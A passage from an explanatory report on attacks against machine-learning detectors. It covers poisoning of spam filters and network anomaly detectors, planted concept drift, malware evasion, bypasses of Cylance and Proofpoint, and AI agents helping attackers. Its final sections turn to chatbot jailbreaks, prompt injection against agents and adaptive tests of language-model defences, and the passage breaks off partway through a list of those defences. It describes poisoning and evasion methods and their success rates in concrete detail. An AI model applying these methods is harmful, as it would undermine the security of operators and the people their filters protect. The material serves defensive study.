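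In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills each email with as many words as possible. Adding a word does not change any other word's score, so a longer list never weakens the attack. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 genuine emails and 5,000 spam emails, and "invoice" appears in 50 of the genuine emails and no spam. Its unadjusted score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing it, the word appears in 2% of spam and 1% of genuine mail, and its score rises to 0.66. The same 101 emails also raise the scores of tens of thousands of other words.

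Nelson and colleagues tested this with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. Their most effective realistic attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real emails.

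The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails combined. Limiting the length of training emails would therefore stop the simplest version of the attack, although the attacker could spread the words over more messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one expected message without affecting other mail. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing the names of a rival, its products and its staff. After retraining on this spam, the filter may block the rival's bid. With 5,000 original training emails and 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed that message's classification 60% of the time. The test used just 20 target messages, so the percentage is rough.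 The attack needs no access to the customer's computers, and the customer may never notice that a bid is missing.

### Gradual poisoning of a traffic monitor

Many network monitors learn only from normal traffic. They need regular retraining, as do the attack detectors in industrial plants, and an attacker can use that retraining to make a future attack look normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied this problem with data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. Four patterns were enough to describe most of the normal variation in traffic across the network's links. For each new measurement, the detector subtracts whatever these patterns explain and looks at the remainder:

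raise an alarm if (length of the remainder)² > cutoff

The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, and wants the flood to cross the network unnoticed. During the week before, he adds useless traffic, called chaff, to the route he intends to use, which makes traffic there vary more. PCA picks out the directions with the most variation, so when the operator retrains the detector, its patterns shift towards that route. The flood then looks like normal variation and leaves only a small remainder.

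The detector originally missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic along the route doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. To do this, the attacker needed to know only how much traffic was already entering the network at the hub he controlled. He added the extra traffic, or chaff, when existing traffic was above average, which increased the variation more than adding it at random did.

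The attacker can do better still by adding chaff gradually, which Rubinstein and colleagues call a boiling frog attack. The operator retrains the detector each week and leaves out any traffic that the current version has flagged, so a sudden burst of chaff might never reach the training data. The attacker instead starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector compares each week's traffic with a model trained on the previous week's traffic, which already contains some chaff. When traffic grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

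*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) introduced a defence that makes the model less sensitive to extreme values. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each value's distance from the mean, so a few large values can dominate the result. The defence instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 35, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

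The new detector also sets its alarm cutoff to allow for more extreme values in normal traffic. It resisted poisoning much better than the original on nearly all routes through the network, and performed about as well when nobody was poisoning the data. This makes it more attractive than most of the fixed protections, since the operator loses little accuracy and can keep retraining. The method still works only if the attacker supplies less than half of the data. If three of the five readings were false, the median would be false as well.

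### How a detector's memory affects poisoning

The speed of gradual poisoning depends on how much old data the model keeps. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out this relationship exactly for a simple detector. The detector represents each input, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It flags any input further than a fixed radius r from the centre, which is the average of the training points, and learns only from inputs it accepts.

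Suppose the detector has a fixed memory of n points. When it accepts a new point, it updates the centre as follows:

new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre) ÷ n

When this rule adds a point, it discards one point's worth of the old average. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies far outside the radius. Each poisoned input moves the centre furthest when the attacker places it at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The new point is then at distance r from the centre and moves it by r ÷ n. The accepted region moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out and move the centre by the same distance again. After i attack points, the centre has moved i ÷ n radii. With a memory of 1,000 points, moving it five radii takes 5,000 attack points.

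If the detector never forgets, each new point has less influence than the one before. A detector that starts with n points gives the first new point a weight of 1 ÷ (n + 1), the next 1 ÷ (n + 2), and so on. The total movement, measured in radii, is:

1 ÷ (n + 1) + 1 ÷ (n + 2) + … + 1 ÷ (n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i ÷ n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more and more slowly. To move the centre by D radii, the attacker needs at least n × (e^D − 1) points, where e is about 2.718. For five radii and a starting memory of 1,000, the minimum is 1,000 × (148.4 − 1), or about 147,000 points.

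| Distance to move the centre | Attack points with a fixed memory of 1,000 | Attack points with a memory growing from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,100 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,400 |

The growing memory helps against attacks that look very different from normal inputs, but it gives little extra protection against an attacker who needs to move the centre only one radius.

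A long memory also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes. If normal traffic shifts by half a radius and stays there, a detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 points moves its centre 90% of the way after about 2,300 new points. A memory that has just started growing from 1,000 needs 9,000 points, and one that has already reached 100,000 needs 900,000. By then, the traffic may well have changed again. A shorter memory adapts faster but is easier to poison, because each new point counts for more. A fixed memory of 10,000 is a possible compromise, but compared with 1,000 it slows both the attack and legitimate adaptation by a factor of ten.

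Changing which old point the model discards does not remove the problem. Discarding one at random gives the attacker the same progress on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point nearest to the new one, which keeps the remaining points varied. The attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points he sent, and in data with many dimensions it was faster than under the averaging rule.

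So far, the attacker has supplied every new point. If genuine inputs keep arriving, they pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the inputs. On average, his points push the centre forward by v ÷ n radii per input. When the centre is D radii from its starting position, the genuine inputs pull it back by (1 − v) × D ÷ n. The centre stops moving when these are equal:

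D = v ÷ (1 − v)

An attacker with 5% of the inputs can move the centre by at most 0.05 radii, however long he continues. He needs half of the inputs to move it one radius and 83% to move it five. Limiting the attacker's share therefore protects this detector better than lengthening its memory.

This limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting genuine inputs. As the centre moves away, some genuine inputs may fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects them and stops learning from them, so the attacker supplies a larger share of the inputs it does learn from. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a set share of genuine inputs, the operator restores an earlier, safe version. With a cap of 1% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the inputs, the centre's average movement stays below about 0.06 radii.

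These results are exact because the detector is simple, and the numbers do not carry over to a neural network. But they show that a defence needs a limit on how much any attacker can contribute and a way to notice when genuine inputs start to fail.

### Planting false drift

Some systems retrain only when a drift detector detects a change, rather than on a fixed schedule. An attacker can target the detector to try to control when the model learns. Korycki and Krawczyk call this adversarial concept drift in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. Unlike a spammer trying to evade the current filter, one who plants false drift wants the provider to replace it with a worse one.

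Many drift detectors work in two stages. When the classifier's error rate or some property of the inputs begins to change, the detector issues a warning, and the system starts saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them. If the change continues, the detector confirms the drift and the system replaces the old classifier. An attacker who sets off the warning and keeps sending false data could therefore supply much of the new classifier's training data, while the system throws away older, cleaner examples.

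Planted drift can make a model adapt to a change that has not happened, or slow its adaptation to one that has. For example, if real spammers switch from "prize" to "gift", an attacker could send many contradictory examples at the same time so that the filter takes longer to learn the new word.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that corrupt individual examples from attacks that inject a false concept, a consistent set of examples that imitates a real change. Scattered corruption looks more like noise, which a robust learning method can partly ignore. A false concept is harder to reject, and existing detectors cannot distinguish it from real drift because they are designed to detect change, which both produce.

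Their own detector is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the incoming data, and it treats a rise in reconstruction errors as a sign of drift. Their training method reduces the influence of corrupted examples, and the detector was more robust than existing ones in their experiments. Even so, the most convincing false concept would look exactly like a plausible real change. Nobody could tell the two apart from the numbers alone, so someone would have to check where the data came from or whether the labels are right.

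### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

A drift detector that sends unusual inputs to an analyst can also make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool the classifier with an input that doesn't look unusual. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested such attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, published in August 2026.

The defender in their experiment uses a small neural network to classify programs and either CADE or Transcendent to detect drift. An analyst examines the 500 programs that the drift detector ranks as most unusual in a month's collection of 6,212 Windows programs in one test and 4,103 Android apps in the other. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious program harmless and the drift detector leaves it out of the 500.

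The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and uses it to build substitute models. He then finds one set of changes to apply to all his malware. He can raise the values of features but not lower them, and on Windows he can alter only 17 of the 2,381 features without risk of breaking the program. As in several of the earlier tests, the researchers altered lists of feature values and did not build working malware.

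They also tested poisoning. The attacker applies the same changes to harmless programs, which enter the training data correctly labeled. The classifier may then learn to associate the changes with harmless software, which makes them a backdoor trigger. The table shows how often altered malware fooled the classifier without a drift detector. The attacker's substitute model was a neural network like the defender's, and the attacker inserted 1,000 poisoned examples in the Windows test and 4,000 in the Android test.

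| Data and largest allowed change | Fooled the original classifier | Fooled the poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, a quarter of a feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, half of a feature's range | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, a feature's full range | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 100.0% |

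The high success rates after poisoning are weaker evidence that retraining is dangerous than they seem. The larger changes already fooled the original classifier nearly every time, so poisoning could raise their success rate only slightly. It raised the rate more for small changes, especially on Android.

Once the attacker also had to avoid the drift detector, larger changes could make the attack less successful. Very large feature values put a program on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, but they also make it unlike any program in the training data. CADE therefore places it far from the centre of the harmless class and sends it to the analyst.

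Transcendent responded differently when it used the same kind of compressed representation as CADE. It rates a program as typical if the program lies well inside the boundary of its assigned class. Large changes designed to fool a classifier move malware far into the harmless side, so Transcendent may rate it as typical even when it is far from every real harmless program. A defender could run both detectors so that an attacker would have to pass two different tests, but the study did not try this.

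More poison could also reduce the attacker's success. CADE's autoencoder has to place poisoned examples far enough apart to rebuild each one, and there is little room near the harmless centre. As the number of poisoned examples grows, it places programs with the trigger further out, where CADE is more likely to flag them. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of these programs from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned examples increased from 100 to 1,000.

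That protection is partly accidental, since the distance did not grow with a larger autoencoder on the same data. An attacker who knows about the effect can use less poison and smaller changes. The experiment also assumed that every example added during retraining came from the attacker, which is far from normal. The result is still useful to defenders because it shows that an attack tuned against a classifier alone may fail against the whole system.

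### Evasive malware with the wrong label

An attacker can poison a model without trying to. Suppose criminals disguise malware to get past a popular antivirus product, and another company uses that product's verdicts to label its training data. The disguised malware enters the data labeled as harmless, and the company's next model learns to accept it.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026), Košťál and Jureček used five automatic tools to disguise real Windows malware from two collections, for example by adding unused sections or compressing the file. EMBER, a widely used research classifier, then missed 98% of the programs it had originally detected in one collection and 92% in the other.

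They added some of these programs to the training data of new classifiers. They varied the share of the training data that was disguised malware, from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of that malware that carried the wrong label, from none to all of it. They trained 99 classifiers for each of two collections, one labelled by malware family and the other by type.

In the family collection, a classifier trained without any disguised malware missed 26.1% of it. After retraining on data that included 0.5% disguised programs, all mislabeled, the classifier missed 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary test data was 0.996 before and after retraining. The operator would have seen no sign of a problem, because the test data did not contain the disguised malware.

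The same programs made the classifier stronger when they were labelled correctly. In the family collection, the miss rate generally fell if no more than 10% of the disguised programs were mislabelled, and rose if 20% or more were. In the type collection, where the original classifier already missed 72.9%, it tolerated about 20% wrong labels. Defenders who can label disguised malware reliably therefore gain from including it in their training data.

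The size of the effect may be specific to these collections. The family collection contains many similar programs from a few families, and the classifier trained on it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. Košťál and Jureček also chose which labels to make wrong instead of taking wrong labels from a real product. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they tested resisted the disguises fairly well, so a company that relied on those products might have few wrong labels, while one that relied on a weaker classifier could easily have many.

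### What this means for self-training

Self-training is the worst case of this problem, because the model that the attacker has fooled also supplies the labels. It labels any disguised malware it misses "harmless", and the malware keeps that wrong label if it enters the training data.

Suppose the toy filter gives "prize" a weight of +3 because it appears in 8% of spam and 1% of genuine mail, and "free" a weight of +2 because it appears in 16% of spam and 4% of genuine mail. The spammer sends many copies of the "free prize" message disguised with "meeting" and "report". The filter delivers them and labels them genuine, until they make up 4% of all the mail with that label. Both words are now much more common in mail labeled genuine, so if the spam examples stay the same, the weight of "prize" falls to about 0.7 and that of "free" to about 1. An undisguised "free prize" message now scores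 1.7, and the filter delivers it.

This is the self-poisoning that Alam and colleagues observed, except that an attacker can choose which mistake the model repeats. A confidence threshold gives some protection by keeping malware that barely evades the model out of the training data. But an attacker can keep changing a program until the model classifies it as harmless with high confidence. ADAPT keeps the original labelled data in every round, which limits how far one round can move the model, just as a longer memory slows the movement of Kloft and Laskov's centre.

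No attacker was trying to influence the labels in Piet and colleagues' work on jailbreaks, so their results do not settle the question. Their active monitoring is a better safeguard than the threshold, because a test of what a prompt does to a language model may catch prompts that the detector misses. Self-training is safest when a second source of labels makes different mistakes from the model and people check at least a sample of the inputs that the model accepts with high confidence, since an analyst who looks only at uncertain cases will miss the successful attacks.

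### Testing new data before accepting it

Defenders can also test what new data would do to a model before they deploy it. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each email in four steps:

1. It draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing collection.
2. It trains one small filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
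3. It compares how many of the 50 test emails each filter classifies correctly.
4. It repeats this five times and rejects the new email if the average loss is too large.

The small training set makes the effect of a single email easy to see. Each dictionary attack email reduced the number of genuine emails the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8. None of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

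RONI could not detect the focused attack because that attack targets one future message, and the test emails may include nothing like it. Every defence of this kind can detect only the harm that shows up on its test data, as the unchanged F1 in Košťál and Jureček's experiment also shows. An operator who wants to detect poisoning that uses disguised malware has to include disguised malware in the test data. It also helps to include examples of the messages or programs that would do the most harm if misclassified.

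The test data have to be trustworthy as well. Nelson and colleagues tried another defence, which trained a filter on half of the training data and tested it on the other half to choose new cutoffs for spam and genuine mail. Genuine mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but even with 1% poison, the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure". Both halves came from the same poisoned collection. A test set is better if attackers cannot add to it and people have checked its labels.

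Such a set goes out of date, so the operator has to add new examples carefully, and some old ones are worth keeping too. Traffic that grows by 5% a week changes little from one week to the next, but after ten weeks it is 63% above the starting level. Comparing each new model with a much older version as well as with the last one makes gradual poisoning easier to notice. This comparison will also flag legitimate growth, so somebody has to investigate whether the change is legitimate or an attack.

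RONI trains ten filters to test each email, which is practical for a small spam filter, but operators of larger models usually have to test whole batches. If they reject a batch whenever the new model performs worse, an attacker can block updates by adding a small amount of obvious poison to every batch. Operators can reduce this risk by dividing the data by source and testing each part separately, so that they can discard the bad part and still update the model with the rest.

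### Limiting sources and restoring earlier versions

The limit of v ÷ (1 − v) is a reason for operators to restrict how much training data any one source can supply. A spam filter could accept only a few training emails per sender each week, and a malware company could limit how many files it uses from a single account. These limits work only if new identities are hard to get, because an attacker with 1,000 email accounts can stay below the limit on each one. An operator may therefore have to count all new or unverified accounts as one source.

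The operator also has to limit the quantity the model learns from, which may not be the number of messages. SpamBayes learns from words, and the dictionary attack made up only 2% of the messages but contained several times more words than all the other mail. A limit on the number of emails would have missed most of the attacker's influence.

If poison gets through anyway, the operator can restore an earlier version of the model, as Kloft and Laskov suggest. This requires saved copies of old models and a record of which data went into each one. If the poisoned examples stay in the training data, the next retraining will bring the problem back. Restoring the earlier version also discards whatever the model has since learned about new attacks, so the operator should remove the suspect data and retrain promptly.

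After gradual poisoning, the right version to restore is harder to choose, because no single update did the damage. In the boiling frog attack, last week's detector is already partly poisoned, and the operator may have to go back to a version from before the first week of chaff. Saved copies are most useful if the operator keeps them for longer than a patient attacker is likely to spend poisoning the detector.

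## The case that crafted attacks are rare in practice

Guarding against patient, calculating attackers takes staff time that defenders could spend on more ordinary problems, which cause most of the damage according to the fourth view. Attackers seldom study a model's weights or gradients, because guesses and old tricks are enough, and many of a model's failures involve no attacker.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, make this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They reviewed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system. In a later talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only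 three of the papers gave any cost in money, and that none measured the attacker's labour.

### Simple tricks on phishing pages

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Few companies publish their security failures, so these low counts are weak evidence on their own that crafted attacks are rare.

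Better evidence came from the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to judge whether a web page imitates a known brand and passes doubtful pages to analysts. In July 2022 it was uncertain about 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. The rest were simply unlike the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

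Among the 100 pages, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the name (16). Some pages combined several. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in images. The pages showed no sign that attackers had calculated gradients.

However, this way of choosing pages would have missed the most successful calculated attacks, because a page that the detector was confident was harmless would never have reached an analyst. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they would have missed changes too small to see. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure how any page was made. Their results are stronger evidence that ordinary change caused most of this detector's uncertain classifications, and that crude alterations were enough to cause many of the others, than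 that calculated attacks are rare.

A crudely altered phishing page can still do serious harm if it looks convincing to its victim. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the detector's vendor supplied were poorly made, but some of the better ones fooled most participants, including IT experts.

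### Detectors that give attackers little to learn from

A model is usually one part of a larger system, and an attacker has to get past the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that Facebook uses against spam:

1. The system checks whether a script or bot is performing the action.
2. It checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. It looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast.
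4. It examines the content itself, often with the kind of neural network that researchers like to attack.

The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated probing that many black-box attacks need. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if the people subject to its decisions may not know whether, when or why it acted. A "closed" system, like an invisible one, keeps its code secret, but its users can submit an input and see the result. The spammer in the toy example faced a closed system, since he could send himself messages and check whether they arrived.

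Even against closed systems, the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, which returned a probability for each page. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. The third-place contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and was done by day 12. Both relied on knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with a script that needed little human work.

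### Intrusion detectors and daily retraining

Network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of an attack and alert the operator's staff, are among the hardest systems for an outsider to study. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, draft of 31 March 2026) maps the difficulties with an attack tree, a diagram that starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the conditions for reaching it.

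The tree has two main branches. In the first, the attacker changes the list of numbers the model receives, which requires access to the inside of the detector. In the second, he changes the traffic itself so that the detector calculates the numbers he wants. The second approach is more realistic, but he has to know or guess which features the detector uses, and he can't check his guesses because only the operator's staff see the alerts.

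The altered traffic must also still work. A computer that receives a packet with a false length in its header will discard it, and changes to the packet's contents may disable the attack. Many features depend on each other or on the victim. An attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, and has no direct control over how many packets the victim sends back.

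elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches that might work from outside, each with a drawback:

- The attacker can add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the model, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect.
- He can infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, which also vary for unrelated reasons. This takes time and increases the risk that somebody notices him.
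- He can train a substitute model on traffic he has intercepted. The published attack of this kind assumed that he had half of the target's training data.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also treats blind changes as the most practical attack. It repeats a finding from earlier work by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, so it is not independent confirmation of that finding.

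elShehaby and Matrawy then tested what would happen if an attacker somehow overcame the obstacles. They gave him the model's gradients and let him change the feature values directly. The targets were a small neural network, a convolutional neural network (a type common in image recognition) and a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features like the toy filter. The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a collection of staged attacks and harmless traffic recorded over several days.

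The researchers retrained each model daily on a random sample from all the days so far. None of the new training data contained altered traffic. The attacker kept using the gradients from the first day. The table shows how much malicious traffic each model missed under PGD, the step-by-step method also used in adversarial training:

| Model | Missed before the attack | Missed on the first day | Missed after one retraining | Missed after two |
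|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining clearly weakened these attacks. A calculated change moves an input just across the boundary between malicious and harmless, and it is designed for one particular set of weights. When retraining moves the boundary, the same change may no longer be enough to cross it. In the toy filter, the word "meeting" stops helping the attacker once its weight is close to zero.

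The convolutional network's original drop in accuracy, to 58%, overstates how well the attack evaded detection. Accuracy fell that far mainly because the researchers also altered harmless traffic, and the published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about three quarters of it. An attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to alter other people's traffic.

The experiment also leaves out an obvious response by the attacker, calculating new gradients after each update. Even when the attacker used outdated gradients, the small neural network missed more than a tenth of the malicious traffic. The benefit also doesn't appear in every study. McFadden and colleagues found that an attack prepared in advance almost always still worked after monthly updates to Android malware detectors, and in the KronoDroid study the attack success rate was slightly higher with retraining than without.

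elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, since those never depended on the gradients. Their experiment therefore supports retraining mainly as a defence against the attacks they consider least practical.

### Gmail, Cylance and Proofpoint

Three cases show how far attackers and security researchers have gone against real products. In the Gmail case, the attackers were criminals. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to accept them. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

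This is deliberate data poisoning, although it requires only a large supply of accounts and no mathematics. Bursztein recommended limiting each source's share of the training data, comparing new models with old ones, and testing the new models on trusted examples. He did not say which of these measures had stopped the four attempts, or whether any of the attempts had partly succeeded.

Bursztein also described an evasion attack that closely resembles the toy example. If an email contained the same kind of attachment section several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. A spammer filled an earlier, invisible section with the names of reputable websites. Because the reader never saw these names, the attack avoided the usual drawback of adding innocent words.

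Cylance promoted its malware detector as needing few updates. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company retrained its models only about every six months. Two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian firm, bought the product and reverse-engineered it to see how it scored files. They found that it gave special treatment to certain trusted programs. They then copied strings of text from one of those programs, an online game, and added them to the end of malicious files.

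About 84% of the files got through, although their malicious code was unchanged. On a scale from -1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000, the WannaCry ransomware's score rose from -1,000 to 545. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) notes that the method succeeded only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. Even at that rate, an unskilled attacker could have used it.

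The researchers made the bypass public on 18 July 2019. Three days later BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, said it had fixed the version that scored files on its own servers and would update customers' computers within days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company denied that the bypass was universal, but described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining.

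The repair was fast, but it probably did not prevent all attacks of this type. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, judged that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering, and it advised customers to use other layers of detection. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of the researchers who found the flaw likewise said that a real solution would require retraining the model and relying much less on text strings.

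Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into email headers, according to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to learn what kind of email would score well. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the resulting emails got past the live system.

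In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint pointed out that customers commonly used this spam engine with another scoring service, and offered them measures they could apply themselves. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

The Cylance and Proofpoint attacks were demonstrations, so they do not refute the claim that criminals rarely carry out such attacks. But they undermine the assumption that outsiders can't learn how a detector scores its inputs. Cylance wrote its scores to a log file on the customer's computer, and Proofpoint sent its scores out with the mail. A detector stays hard to study only if its operator keeps such information private, which is difficult when anyone can buy the product.

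### Whether AI agents make crafted attacks cheap

Much of the fourth view depends on labour being expensive. In a 2022 exchange quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that an attacker spends little effort calculating an adversarial example compared with building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious common pattern.

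AI agents can now do some of that work. The attacker in the US Government Accountability Office's June 2026 case used them to find and test new techniques. Criminals could already pay for similar help in 2018, when Bursztein reported underground services that tested files against antivirus products, or that disguised files and came with a warranty. Agents could make such testing cheaper and more varied, because they can look for a new technique when the old ones fail.

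Lower costs would matter most to defenders who rely on fast updates to make attacks unprofitable. An attack pays if:

earnings per day × days until the update > cost of preparing the attack

Suppose a disguise earns a spammer $300 a day and a specialist charges $5,000 to develop it. If the provider updates its filter every 30 days, the spammer earns $9,000 and makes a profit, but if it updates every week, he earns only $2,100 and loses money. If an agent can develop the disguise for $200, the spammer profits even against daily updates.

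It is not yet clear how far costs have fallen. One case does not show how common the practice is or what the attacker saved. Other results from 2026 suggest that crafting attacks is still technically difficult, since most leading antivirus products resisted Košťál and Jureček's automatic disguises fairly well and Li and colleagues' rewritten programs usually failed. Agents that keep revising their attempts could well do better than either.

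Agents also can't learn from results they never see. An attacker who buys an antivirus product can have agents test it thousands of times on his own computers. But if a network monitor reports only to its operator, agents get no more feedback from it than a human attacker would. Because agents can run many tests with little human effort, limits on queries and feedback become more valuable. Bursztein recommended both, though he warned that per-account limits had encouraged a black market in accounts and IP addresses.

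Cheaper labour may not lead criminals to use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the one that works best and repeats. Agents make this kind of trial and error easier. Attacks could therefore become much more carefully optimised even if Apruzzese and colleagues are still right that real attackers don't compute gradients. A defender who had prepared only for crude tricks would then be poorly protected.

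### Public chatbots

Most of the obstacles that protect an intrusion detector don't protect a public chatbot. Anyone can open an account, send a prompt and read the answer. The attacker doesn't have to keep a program working or a packet valid. If he does want gradients, he can calculate them on a downloaded language model and try the resulting prompt on the chatbot.

Many attackers don't need gradients to attack a chatbot, as the hundreds of handwritten jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' collection show. Real attackers may therefore rely on guesswork against chatbots too, but deliberate attacks on chatbots are not rare. A developer who waits for evidence of gradient-based attacks before testing a chatbot's defences would miss the attacks that people are already making.

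How easily an attacker can test a prompt injection depends on the AI agent he is targeting. He can't watch a stranger's agent read the email he sends, but if the agent is a public product, he can open his own account and test the attack there. An agent a company built for its own staff is harder to test against, particularly if it never replies to outsiders.

Chatbot providers can get some of the protection Facebook has by looking for automated use and limiting suspicious accounts. They are less able to hide results than operators of spam filters, who can drop a message without telling the sender. A chatbot has to answer its user, and an attacker learns even from a refusal that he needs to try something else.

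## Whether training on past attacks stops new ones

Developers can use successful jailbreaks to improve a chatbot, while attackers use its refusals to improve their prompts. Updating is most valuable if learning from one attack also helps the model resist attacks nobody has tried, because attackers can evade a model that blocks only close copies of past attacks by switching to a different one.

Passing a static test, which uses a fixed set of known attacks, doesn't show whether a model has learned something general or only those attacks. To find out, researchers test it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack to defeat it.

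### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers have long used adaptive tests in work on image classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten adversarial-example detectors they examined. They looked for a change that fooled the classifier and the detector together, rather than the classifier alone.

The next year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which made the harmful changes harder to find but did not remove them. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. By 2020, many developers were running adaptive tests, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences by tailoring each attack more closely to the defence.

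Researchers choose which defences to attack, so these counts don't give the failure rate of all defences. But they show that developers repeatedly mistook resistance to existing attacks for resistance to new ones, even when they were trying to avoid that mistake.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a model trained on altered images prepared in advance soon fails against new ones. They say adversarial training works better if it finds new alterations as the model learns, but only against the kinds of alteration it searches for.

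### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that developers of language-model defences have overlooked these lessons. Many developers tested their defences on lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general attack program without adapting it. The researchers retested 12 defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the text the model reads. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted material.
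- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to block suspicious inputs or outputs.
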